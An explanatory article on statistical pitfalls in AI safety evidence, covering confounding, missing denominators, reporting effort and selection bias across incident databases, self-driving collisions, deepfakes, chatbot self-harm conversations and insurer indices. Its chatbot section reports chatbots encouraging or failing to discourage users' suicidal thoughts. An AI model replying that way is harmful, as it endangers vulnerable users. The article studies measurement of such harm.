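# Confounding in the statistics used to judge whether deployed AI is safe

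## What does it mean to say that a safety statistic is confounded?

In statistics and epidemiology, confounding is a misleading association between two things that arises because another factor influences both. It matters for judging AI safety because much of the public evidence consists of figures gathered after release: counts of incidents, user complaints, the share of requests a model declines (its refusal rate) and the share of conversations a filter or reviewer marks as suspect (the flag rate). Few of these figures were originally meant to measure safety, and they vary with how many people use a system, what those people ask of it and how hard anyone looks for harm.

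Take an invented case. In one year, people file 20 reports of harm from a chatbot. The next year they file 120. A campaigner concludes that the chatbot has become more dangerous. The company answers that people now hold three times as many conversations with it. A journalist suspects that a much-publicised lawsuit prompted users to report things they would once have kept to themselves. They could all have their facts right, because a count of reports is a product:

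recorded events = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Exposure is the number of opportunities for harm, measured here in conversations. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per conversation, whether or not anyone records them. The reporting probability is the chance that a harmful event is noticed, attributed to the AI, reported and recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) names the same three factors as the ones that a raw incident count combines.

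Suppose use tripled, from 10 million conversations to 30 million, the probability that a harmful event was reported rose 2.5 times, from 4% to 10%, and reports rose sixfold, from 20 to 120. The harm rate then changed by a factor of 6 / (3 × 2.5) = 0.8. The 20 reports in the first year imply 500 harmful events, or 50 per million conversations, and the 120 in the second imply 1,200, or 40 per million. The chatbot became somewhat safer per conversation even though reports rose sixfold. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that in real American conversations about suicide and self-harm, harm per conversation fell to a little over half its earlier level between 2024 and 2025, even as total harm grew.

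The result depends heavily on the 2.5. Use tripled and reports rose sixfold, so reports per use doubled. The harm rate therefore went up if the reporting probability less than doubled, and went down if it more than doubled. The campaigner and the company are arguing about how much that probability rose, which neither of them has measured.

The formula is exact only if each report corresponds to one real event, with no duplicates or false alarms. The reporting probability is also an average over very different kinds of harmful events. If the chatbot spreads among teenagers, whose cases attract more press, that average can rise even though nobody has changed their reporting habits.

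### Four questions and one number

People use a figure like "six times as many reports" to settle at least four different questions.

| Question | Quantity that would answer it | Answer in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm is there? | Exposure × harm rate | Up 2.4 times, from 500 events to 1,200 |
| How much harm is there per use? | Harm rate | Down by a fifth, from 50 per million to 40 |
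| Is model B safer than model A? | The harm rates of both models on the same users and tasks | Unknown |
| Did a safeguard cause the change? | The harm rate with the safeguard, against the rate in the same conversations without it | Unknown |

A health service planning its crisis lines needs the 1,200, while a parent wondering about a single conversation needs something closer to the 40. Neither number helps much in choosing between two models, because the models may serve different people, and differences in case mix (the make-up of users and tasks) can even reverse the ranking.

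It is harder still to judge whether a safeguard worked if the harm rate was already changing. Suppose the rate had fallen from 50 to 45 to 40 in successive years when the company introduced a new filter, and the next reading was 38. That is an improvement on the previous reading, but the existing trend pointed to 35, so by that measure the filter appears to have made things worse. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) describes this problem in evaluations of AI deployments generally, where outcomes improve after launch but the estimated effect is negative once the analyst projects the earlier trend forward. The projection is a guess about what would have happened without the deployment, but the simple before-and-after comparison also relies on a guess, that nothing would have changed.

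Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study tries to learn its estimand. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that "a dataset does not determine its own estimand", since the same records can serve a plain description or a causal comparison. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a complete estimand specifies the population, the treatment, the comparator, the outcome and any variables the analysis conditions on, and researchers should fix it before they collect data. Otherwise they can switch to whichever quantity looks best after seeing the results. A similar rule for drug trials also requires researchers to decide how to handle events that intervene after treatment starts. In a chatbot study, such an event might be a user switching the safeguard off halfway through.

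For the invented case, a usable estimand might be the difference in harmful replies per million conversations, among adult American users in the six months after launch, between a world where every conversation had the new filter and a world where none did. The template that Mengesha and colleagues offer for monitoring instead counts the risk events that occur among certain subjects, given a certain opportunity for harm, in a certain period. It is a good way to establish how much harm there is, in total or per use, but it has no comparator, so it can't express a question about what a safeguard did. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators of any deployed system first state the claim, then ask what evidence would support it. They think evaluators too often begin with the data they already have.

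### Potential outcomes

The standard theory of cause and effect compares what would happen if every conversation had the safeguard with what would happen if none did. Each conversation has two potential outcomes: Y¹, which is 1 if harm occurs with the safeguard and 0 if it doesn't, and Y⁰, which is defined the same way without the safeguard. The safeguard has an effect on that conversation if Y¹ and Y⁰ differ. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single conversation. Researchers instead estimate the average effect over the whole population, E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰].

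They can directly compute a different quantity, the average outcome among conversations that had the safeguard minus the average among conversations that did not. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, the standard epidemiology text, illustrate the difference with 20 imaginary heart patients. Of the 13 who receive a transplant, 7 die (54%), and of the 7 who do not, 3 die (43%). Because the example is made up, the book can list both potential outcomes for every patient. Ten of the 20 would have died if all had received transplants, and 10 would have died if none had. Transplants therefore make no difference on average, even though the death rate is higher among the patients who received them. That gap is what one would expect if surgeons gave the transplants to the sicker patients.

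The set-up assumes that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. When it does, this is called interference. For example, a chatbot user without the filter could discover a harmful trick and post it where users with the filter can read it.

### Confounding and its neighbours

Hernán and Robins use "confounding" only for bias that arises because the treatment and the outcome share a cause. One of their examples is aspirin. Suppose it halves the risk of death over five years. Doctors prescribe it mostly to people with a high risk of cardiovascular death, so people on aspirin might still die at 1.5 times the rate of people who don't take it. A doctor who stopped prescribing it for that reason would be making a serious mistake. A chatbot company can produce the same pattern by switching on its strictest filter first for accounts with a history of troubling conversations.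 Those accounts will then show more harm than the rest even if the filter works well.

Formally, there is no confounding given a set of prior characteristics S when the potential outcomes are independent of the treatment within each level of S (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013, *On the definition of a confounder*). This means that among users with the same characteristics S, knowing who got the filter doesn't help predict how they would have fared with it or without it.

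Statisticians used to call a variable a confounder if it was associated with both the treatment and the outcome. VanderWeele and Shpitser explain why this definition fails: some variables meet it, yet adjusting for them creates bias. Hernán and Robins give an example about exercise and cervical cancer. Health-conscious women exercise more and also see their doctors more, so smear tests are associated with exercise. A pre-cancerous lesion affects the test and also leads to cancer, so the test is associated with cancer too. The test causes neither exercise nor cancer, and the comparison is sound without adjustment, but adjusting for the test biases it. Adjusting for every available variable is therefore not a safe default.

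Several other faults in safety statistics involve no common cause at all.

Missing exposure is the simplest case. The sixfold rise in reports comes partly from a tripling of use, and the remedy is to find out how much the AI was used and divide the reports by that amount. When a new model is being judged, however, the extra use may be an effect of the model, because a better model may attract more users, rather than a common cause of the model and the harm. Dividing by use is still right for estimating harm per conversation, but not for estimating how the release changed the total amount of harm in the world.

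A change in measurement is harder to correct. A low reporting probability does not distort a trend if it stays constant, because it cancels when one year's count is divided by another's. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they prefer trends to absolute levels. But the comparison is biased if the probability changes over time or differs between the groups being compared. Hernán and Robins describe doctors who suspect that a drug damages the liver and so monitor the patients taking it more closely. The closer monitoring alone will lead them to find more liver damage in those patients. Journalists and auditors who concentrate on the newest model will likewise find more problems with it. The remedy is to keep the measurement constant, or to check a sample of cases carefully enough to learn how many the usual process misses.

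The least intuitive source of confounding is selection into the data, which can bias a comparison when both the treatment and the outcome affect which cases are included. Imagine 1,000 conversations on an old model and 1,000 on a new one, with 10 harmful conversations on each. Every harmful conversation enters the file because the user complains. The company also audits one in ten of the harmless conversations on the new model, and none on the old. The file now holds 10 old-model conversations, all of them harmful, and 109 new-model conversations, of which 10 are harmful. The harm rates in the file are 100% and 9%, even though the two models are equally safe. Dividing by the number of conversations in the file does not help, because the file includes a different share of each model's harmless conversations. It helps to sample conversations without regard to how they turned out, or at least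 to know each one's chance of being included, so that an analyst can weight it accordingly.

In ordinary use, "confounded" covers several different problems. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that incident counts are "confounded by" the frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of deployment and the propensity to report. All three do affect the counts, but the first is the harm rate itself, which most readers want to know and which can hardly confound its own measurement. Mengesha and colleagues use a better verb when they say that the counts "conflate" the factors. Economists and statisticians often say "selection bias" where epidemiologists say "confounding", and *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies in medicine, warns that people regularly mistake one for the other.

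The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An analyst who hears that a rise in reports is "confounded" might adjust for users' age and country, but that does nothing to correct for a surge in reporting. According to *COSMOS-E*, researchers can adjust for confounding afterwards if they have measured the right variables well, but they usually can't repair flawed data collection or selection once a study is under way. This is a little too pessimistic about selection, since Hernán and Robins set out methods of adjusting for it, but those methods need information about why cases are missing, which incident databases rarely have. How much harm there is, in total or per use, is a descriptive question. It involves no treatment, so strictly the answer can't be confounded, though bad measurement can still make it badly wrong.

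### A diagram, and what a coin flip does to it

Epidemiologists distinguish these faults by drawing a diagram. Here it would have five points, labeled model version, case mix, exposure, harm and reports. An arrow from one point to another means that the first influences the second. The arrow from model version to harm is the effect we want to measure when comparing two models. Case mix also has an arrow to harm, because some users and tasks are riskier than others, and one to model version, because cautious customers choose one model and the company steers certain accounts to another. Model version and case mix both have arrows to exposure. Exposure affects the number of harmful events, so it has an arrow to harm, and harm has an arrow to reports. Model version also has a direct arrow to reports, because a much-discussed launch draws scrutiny however the model behaves.

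Confounding arises when case mix affects both which model version is used and how much harm occurs. This links model version to harm through case mix, a route that Hernán and Robins call a backdoor path. An analyst can block it by comparing the two models only within the same kind of users and tasks, provided that the records describe users and tasks well enough. Model version also affects reports directly, and matching on case mix does not remove that effect.

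Random assignment removes the first step of the backdoor path. If a coin flip decides which model a user gets, no characteristic of the user can influence the choice, including characteristics nobody thought to record, so the arrow from case mix to model version disappears. Hernán and Robins call the resulting groups exchangeable, meaning that if the staff had mixed up the labels and treated the other group instead, the expected result would have been the same. They point out that a person's potential outcomes, like their genes, exist before the coin lands, so the coin flip can't depend on them. Chance can still leave the two groups unbalanced, particularly when harm is rare. Larger groups reduce that imbalance but don't reduce confounding.

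Randomization doesn't prevent errors in recording the result. In one of Hernán and Robins's experiments, an investigator randomly either looks up at the sky or doesn't, and sees whether passers-by look up too. When the investigator looks up, 55% of them do, compared with 1% when the investigator doesn't. In another version, the assistant taking notes misses half of the people who look up. That error would reduce the first version's figures to 27.5% and 0.5%. The ratio between them would still be 55, but the difference would fall from 54 percentage points to 27.

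That is the mild case, since the assistant is equally careless in both groups. Suppose instead that a company randomly gives half its users a new safeguard that includes a prominent "report a problem" button, and that the safeguard has no effect on the harm rate, which stays at 40 per million conversations in both groups. Users with the button report 10% of harmful events, and users without it report 4%. The company therefore records 4 events per million with the safeguard and 1.6 without, so the safeguard appears to multiply harm by two and a half even though the randomization was flawless. The trial correctly estimated the safeguard's effect on reports, but the estimand was its effect on harm. To estimate that, the company would need to look for harm in the same way in both groups, for instance by having reviewers read a random sample of conversations from each without knowing which group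 a conversation came from. It would also have to follow up the users who left partway through. If the safeguard annoys some people into quitting, and those people differ in risk from the ones who stay, comparing only the remaining users reintroduces, through selection, the imbalance that randomization had removed.

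## Does a rising count of AI incidents show that AI is becoming more dangerous?

A rising count of AI incidents does not by itself show that AI is becoming more dangerous. The best-known public counts have risen steeply, but their compilers don't know how much the systems were used, and the counts depend largely on what journalists choose to cover. Several research groups have tried to account for use by dividing incidents by some measure of it. They mostly find that harm per use is falling, which may well be true, but their evidence is weak.

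### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database (AIID), launched in 2020, is a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed, or nearly harmed, people, property or the environment. Contributors send in news articles, and human editors group those about the same event into a single entry. The archive gained 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly figure stayed below 100 until 2022.

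The OECD runs a larger and more automated count, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software collects clusters of news stories in many languages, and a language model sorts them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant material. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor counted a record 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. A full year at that average would total about 3,900 incidents, more than ten times the AIID's total for 2025.

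Much of that gap comes from the counting rules. The OECD's software processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week after the first reports can be counted as a separate incident. The software also counts general articles about a problem. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases of chatbots involved in self-harm, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

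The AIID has the opposite problem, because one entry can represent harm to thousands of people. The same search of the AIID found 2 entries for 2024, with one person harmed in each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Two of the 12 entries account for nearly all of that total, and one of them is based on a statement by OpenAI about how many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking. By publishing that statistic, OpenAI helped raise the apparent harm several thousandfold.

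Even the totals for past years are not final. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID's editors keep adding incidents to earlier years. For self-driving cars, the average delay between an event and its report is 170 days, so a growth rate calculated in January will differ from one calculated in December.

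The mix of incidents has also changed. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) describes an analysis that used a language model to sort AIID entries by type. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use, mostly scams and disinformation, have grown eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, deepfake videos have produced more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. According to MIT, which publishes results from this kind of automated sorting, about half of all recorded incidents were intentional. The total count therefore combines misuse of systems that work as their makers intended, such as video generators used for scams, with system failures, such as a car that fails to detect a cyclist, so it doesn't measure either one.

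Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny. He also thinks the recorded cases are a small fraction of the real ones. Both can be true, since a count can be far too low every year and still grow faster than the number of real incidents.

### Incidents per what?

Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the lack of a measure of use, the denominator of a harm rate, is the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Part of the problem is missing data. For example, employers don't have to disclose when software screens a job applicant, and although nearly every Fortune 500 company uses an applicant tracking system, nobody knows how many individual decisions the software shapes. But even with perfect records, someone would have to decide what to count. Santoro gives the example of hospitals,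 which could count at least three things: model outputs, meaning every risk score or alert, whether or not a doctor sees it; AI-assisted decisions, in which a clinician responds to a recommendation; or, most broadly, patient encounters during which any AI was active.

Suppose a hospital treats 10,000 patients a year with some AI running. In the first year, the software produces 2 million outputs, clinicians act on 50,000 recommendations, and 20 patients suffer an adverse outcome linked to the AI. In the second year, the hospital installs more monitoring software. It still treats 10,000 patients, but the software now produces 4 million outputs, clinicians act on 75,000 recommendations, and 30 patients suffer an adverse outcome linked to the AI.

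| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes | 20 | 30 | Up by half |
| Per million model outputs | 10 | 7.5 | Down by a quarter |
| Per 10,000 AI-assisted decisions | 4 | 4 | None |
| Per 1,000 patient encounters | 2 | 3 | Up by half |

All three rates are correct. A patient deciding where to have an operation should look at the rate per encounter, because the extra monitoring has made a stay in this hospital more dangerous, at least in terms of AI-linked harm. The software company will prefer the rate per output, which it could improve further by generating alerts that nobody reads. For a regulator who wants to know whether doctors are using the recommendations well, the rate per decision is probably best, although most hospital records don't yet mark which decisions involved AI.

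None of the three would show that the AI caused the adverse outcomes. As Santoro points out, showing this requires a comparison with care given without AI.

### Self-driving cars, where the miles are known

Regulators do collect a good denominator for self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and the cars' mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues used the collision reports to check how well the AIID, which relies on the press, tracks a more complete record. They say the two records overlap for 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months.

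The AIID never had more than 4 self-driving incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Squaring this shows that either series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Because press reports could arrive late, the researchers also shifted the AIID series by up to six months in each direction. The strongest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and none of the shifts produced a statistically significant correlation.

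They then sorted every month into one of six phases modelled on the course of an epidemic. These run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases based on the AIID matched those based on the state's reports in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced a match in 9.7%. The usual summary of such agreement, Cohen's kappa, is the improvement over chance as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

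(15.3 − 9.7) / (100 − 9.7) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable. The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The state's record had no months in that phase, so the two could have agreed in at most 46% of months.

In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them struck a pedestrian and dragged her along the road. The company's collision reports to California fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, however, self-driving incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge of coverage. The increase was well within the range of chance, but a reader who followed only the AIID would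 have seen no sign that one of the state's two largest fleets had stopped operating.

The correlation of 0.123 doesn't measure how badly journalists sample California's crashes, because the two series cover different vehicles. California's reports concern test vehicles in one state. The 75 AIID incidents include events in other states and Teslas, whose driver-assistance system requires a human to supervise it. One is a complaint about how Tesla advertised its software, and another, from before the period of overlap, involves the navigation app Waze directing drivers towards a wildfire. Also, with so few incidents a month, even a random sample of California's collisions would correlate only weakly with the full record. A fairer test would be to look for each of the AIID's Californian, non-Tesla incidents in the state's files. The researchers later narrow the AIID to such incidents, but they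 use them to identify by eye when companies entered or left the market, and don't repeat the correlation.

The mismatch is a bigger problem for their calculation of incidents per mile. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AIID gained 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. That rate declined by 0.023 per month, or about 1.1 over four years. This would be a large drop from an average of 1.67 if it were real, but the p-value is 0.274, which means that if the rate had no trend, chance would still produce a slope at least this steep about 27% of the time.

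Abraham and colleagues nonetheless conclude that growth in driving, rather than growing risk, explains the incidents. Their data don't support this conclusion. The slope isn't statistically significant, and the numerator includes crashes in Texas or Arizona, and Tesla crashes anywhere, while the denominator omits the miles those cars drove. Even if every car's chance of crashing stayed the same, the calculation would make self-driving look more dangerous if Tesla's fleet grew faster than California's test fleet, and safer if it grew more slowly. The researchers could have used a better numerator, the collisions in California reported by the same companies that report their miles there. Studies that match crashes to miles in this way exist, and they are much stronger evidence than a count of press reports.

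### Deepfakes, where nobody knows the exposure

Deepfakes have no measure of use comparable to miles driven, because nobody records how many synthetic videos people make, how many viewers see them or how many scammers use them. Abraham and colleagues therefore used a proxy based on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, where users can mark a project with a star. They added up the stars on eight popular deepfake projects and halved the value of each star every 24 months, assuming that old tools fall out of use. They used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" as a measure of media attention.

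Their model predicts the number of incidents in each month like this:

expected incidents = star index × exp(a + b₁t + b₂t² + c × search interest)

Here t is time, and the researchers estimated a, b₁, b₂ and c from the data. They gave the star index no coefficient of its own because they assumed that doubling the stars doubles the expected number of incidents, just as doubling the miles driven doubles the expected crashes for a car with a constant crash rate. They treated the gap between actual and expected incidents in each month as the "excess risk". Using 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, they found that this excess jumped in March 2022 and stayed above its earlier level for 43 months.

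There are good reasons to doubt that stars track exposure. Most people who star a project are programmers, and some never run the code. A fraudster can produce a thousand fake videos with one installation, and somebody who uses a commercial app adds no stars. The researchers found the same jump when they repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6 and 12 months. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on the choice of half-life, but it doesn't test whether stars are a reasonable stand-in for use.

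The adjustment for publicity has a similar weakness. Searches rise when journalists pay attention, and that attention may reveal more cases. But searches also rise after serious harm, as when fake images of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. If more harm leads to more searches, adjusting for searches removes some of the harm the analyst is trying to measure. The formula also includes a curve over time. If deepfakes became steadily more harmful per use, the curve would absorb much of the increase, and the "excess" would include only the departures from the curve.

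In the last months of the data, February to September 2025, the AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier stretch. Yet the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average, because the star index used as the denominator had also risen. Abraham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the risk has returned to normal or the denominator has merely grown faster than the numerator. They also give the same 43 months two labels. Under the six-phase scheme the period counts as "endemic and mitigated", but in the main analysis they call it "endemic and unmitigated", because they know of no intervention that has reduced the risk. They conclude that experts should decide on the phase, with the model as one input. That seems sensible, although in this case the experts would have to rely mostly on their own judgment.

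### Chatbots and self-harm: how an assumption became a trend

The most hopeful figure so far is the estimate that harm per conversation about suicide and self-harm fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how many American conversations with chatbots involved a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, so their figure does not rely on press counts.

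One estimate of how many chatbot conversations in the United States involve suicide starts from ChatGPT's weekly users, about 140 million in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025. It uses ChatGPT's share of web traffic to scale these figures up to all the main chatbots, then takes the 18% of users who live in the United States. That gives 34 million Americans a week at the start of the period and 243 million at the end. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to each week and adding up the weeks gives about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

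To estimate harm from the number of conversations, the researchers assumed that the share of bad replies was 60% from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September 2025, and 8% from October on. The assumed share falls as one ChatGPT model replaced another, and the percentages come from OpenAI's own tests. Multiplying the conversations by these shares gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

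| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

The 0.60 for 2024 is just the 60% that went in. The researchers multiplied the number of conversations by 0.60 to get the harm, and dividing by the number of conversations gives 0.60 back. The 0.33 for 2025 is an average of the assumed 60%, 20% and 8%. If use grew in a straight line over the year, about 44% of the conversations took place while the assumed share was 60%, 20% while it was 20%, and 36% while it was 8%:

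0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

The calculation uses no observations of actual harmful conversations. If the researchers had assumed that replies stayed equally bad, they would have found no improvement, however many people used chatbots. For the same reason, an error in the 0.15% that was the same in both years would change the totals but not the rate. The conclusion "safer per use" is therefore largely an assumption about OpenAI's models, which the researchers applied to every other company's.

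OpenAI says it chose test conversations that were highly likely to produce a bad reply, so that there would be room to show improvement. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader found that the new GPT-5 model behaved as desired 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI adds that error rates on such tests are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning ordinary use, but Mengesha and colleagues applied rates of this kind to every conversation.

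This probably exaggerates the amount of harm, and it can also distort the trend. Suppose that only 5% of real conversations are as difficult as the ones in the tests, and that in the rest the chatbot gives a bad reply 2% of the time in both years. The harmful share is then 4.9% in 2024 and 3.6% in 2025, a fall of a little over a quarter, compared with 44% in the original estimate. The number of harmful conversations would more than double, from about 200,000 to about 430,000. The 5% and the 2% are invented, but the published figures don't rule them out.

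Using other results on the same page would also have changed the answer. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations about self-harm found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the older model that most people used in 2024, whereas the assumed drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. OpenAI also estimates that unsatisfactory replies on this subject have fallen by 65% since it began rolling out the new model and other safeguards. The wording suggests that this estimate comes from real use, which would make it more relevant than any test. But OpenAI gives no starting rate, and the estimate covers replies that "do not fully comply" with the company's guidelines. Some of those replies may do no harm, and the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

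The 0.15% figure is also uncertain. It dates from October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every week since January 2024. At the start of that period, ChatGPT had a sixth as many users, and perhaps a different sort of user. OpenAI calls the figure an initial estimate and warns that for such rare events, small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. A detector that catches most real cases will also flag some conversations unrelated to suicide, and when real cases are very rare, these false alarms can outnumber them. The share also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI finds explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking in 0.05% of messages, a third of the figure for weekly users, even though the definition is broader.

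Mengesha and colleagues sort their results into trajectories, according to whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling.

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

They call a case "unclassifiable" when they can't determine one of the trends. They treat each of the four estimates as uncertain by some factor, which in the self-harm case is 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that they are 95% confident the truth lies between half the estimate and double it. They then draw thousands of random values within those ranges and classify the case for each draw. The self-harm case is mitigating in 58.6% of draws, unclassifiable in 31.6% and escalating in 9.8%.

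Those percentages don't fairly represent the uncertainty, because the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, although the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the assumed shares. If they overestimated the number of users, both figures would be too high and the error would cancel out of the rate. A mistake about how much the replies improved would not cancel, and the factor of 2 is a rough judgement about that. The researchers also write that a mitigating trajectory suggests that safeguards are working, which is a stronger reading than the method allows. In this case they entered the improvement as an input, in the form of test scores, so it can't serve as evidence that the safeguards worked outside the tests.

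The improvement may still be real. A model that does much better on the hardest conversations is probably somewhat better on the others, and the clinicians' comparison and the automated tests both found improvement. The finding that total harm rose while replies improved is also plausible, since use tripled, but the "almost half" figure has no firm basis.

### An index for insurers

Insurers would like an equivalent of deaths per mile for AI as a whole, to tell whether the business they cover is getting riskier. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tries to build one for the most advanced systems. Its incident index averages four series: AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic each publish about matters such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. Its usage index combines the number of people using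 ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight.

Between 2023 and 2025, incidents grew 3.8-fold and usage grew 19.3-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by just over 80%. The researchers recalculated the ratio after leaving out each data series in turn, and each pair of series. It fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception left out both the AIID and the lawsuits and kept only the companies' own figures. In that version the ratio rose sharply, partly because those figures are mostly missing for 2023.

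Trout and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their analysis, including that they have only three annual data points. The AIID follows media attention, and they suspect that it misses a growing share of incidents as AI becomes routine. A company that spends more on detection will ban more accounts, and a ban may mean that the company prevented a harm. The number of lawsuits depends on which cases lawyers think they can win. The volume of text that AI processes overstates how much people rely on AI, because newer models process far more text to answer the same question and Google runs AI on ordinary searches. The researchers say the incident index has weak construct validity, meaning that it may not measure what its name suggests.

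Leaving out one series at a time doesn't help with a fault that several series share. By the formula in the previous section, the ratio of recorded incidents to exposure equals the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability. Newspapers didn't publish 19 times as many stories about AI failures in 2025 as in 2023, and courts couldn't have handled 19 times as many cases. If use grows much faster than the capacity to record harm, the ratio will fall even when the harm rate stays the same.

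How far incidents fall relative to use depends greatly on which series are compared. AIID incidents per dollar of business spending dropped by 91% in two years, or about 70% a year. When Trout and colleagues compared OpenAI's moderation figures with the number of ChatGPT messages, which at least come from the same company, the ratio fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. They attribute the smaller drop to OpenAI's growing investment in detection. That may be right, but a small true improvement would produce the same result. An insurer could reasonably conclude that incidents aren't growing as fast as use, but it would be reckless to set premiums on the assumption that AI became five times safer in two years.

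### Ranking companies

Incident counts are even less suited to comparing companies than to comparing years. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three incident databases and removed duplicates, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. It linked these to companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after. That sample excludes private companies, but OpenAI had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

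Apart from Tesla, which is listed mainly because of its cars' driver-assistance features, these are roughly the companies with the most AI users. They are also among the most famous companies in the world, and Allmendinger and colleagues note that databases built on media coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking organisations. Companies' own disclosures do little to correct this bias, because companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in the matched sample in their filings.

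Suppose a famous chatbot has a billion conversations a year, with one harmful event per million conversations. If 2% of those events are recorded in a database, it will have 20 recorded incidents. A little-known competitor has 50 million conversations a year and four harmful events per million, but only 0.5% of these are recorded, so it has one. The famous chatbot has twenty times as many recorded incidents, even though the competitor's is four times as dangerous per conversation.

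Dividing by conversations would reduce the distortion but wouldn't remove it. The famous chatbot and its competitor would each have 0.02 recorded incidents per million conversations, so they would appear equally safe.

It can also be unclear which company is responsible for an incident. Atherton told Booth that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, the reports name Meta but not the tool the scammers used to make it. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Meta's total therefore includes harm done with other companies' models, and those companies may have no incidents recorded against them.

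## How much of a rise in harm reports comes from reporting effort?

Reporting effort sometimes accounts for almost all of a rise in harm reports. In 2025 the American clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation counted 1.5 million reports that involved generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before. One company filed 1.1 million of them after scanning its own training data, and nearly all of those were false alarms. Reports from other sources also multiplied, and nobody has established how much of that increase came from more abuse rather than more effort to find it.

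### Six places to lose an incident

The reporting probability is itself a product of several chances. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a public database:

- Detection: the harm happens in a way that somebody could notice.
- Attribution: somebody recognises it as an AI failure.
- Recording: somebody makes a record of it, and the record survives.
- Disclosure: the record reaches a person who reports it.
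- Capture: the database picks up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of an incident.

Suppose half of events get through each of the six filters. Then 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, of events reach the database. If each filter lets through 60% instead, 4.7% do. The count triples with no change in harm, and none of the six changes is large enough to attract much notice.

Some harms are far more likely to be recorded than others. A shocking reply from an American chatbot that goes viral and forces the company to issue a statement will almost certainly be recorded. By contrast, Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system before anyone has identified the problem. If AI harms shifted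 from the first kind to the second, the number recorded could fall even as total harm grew.

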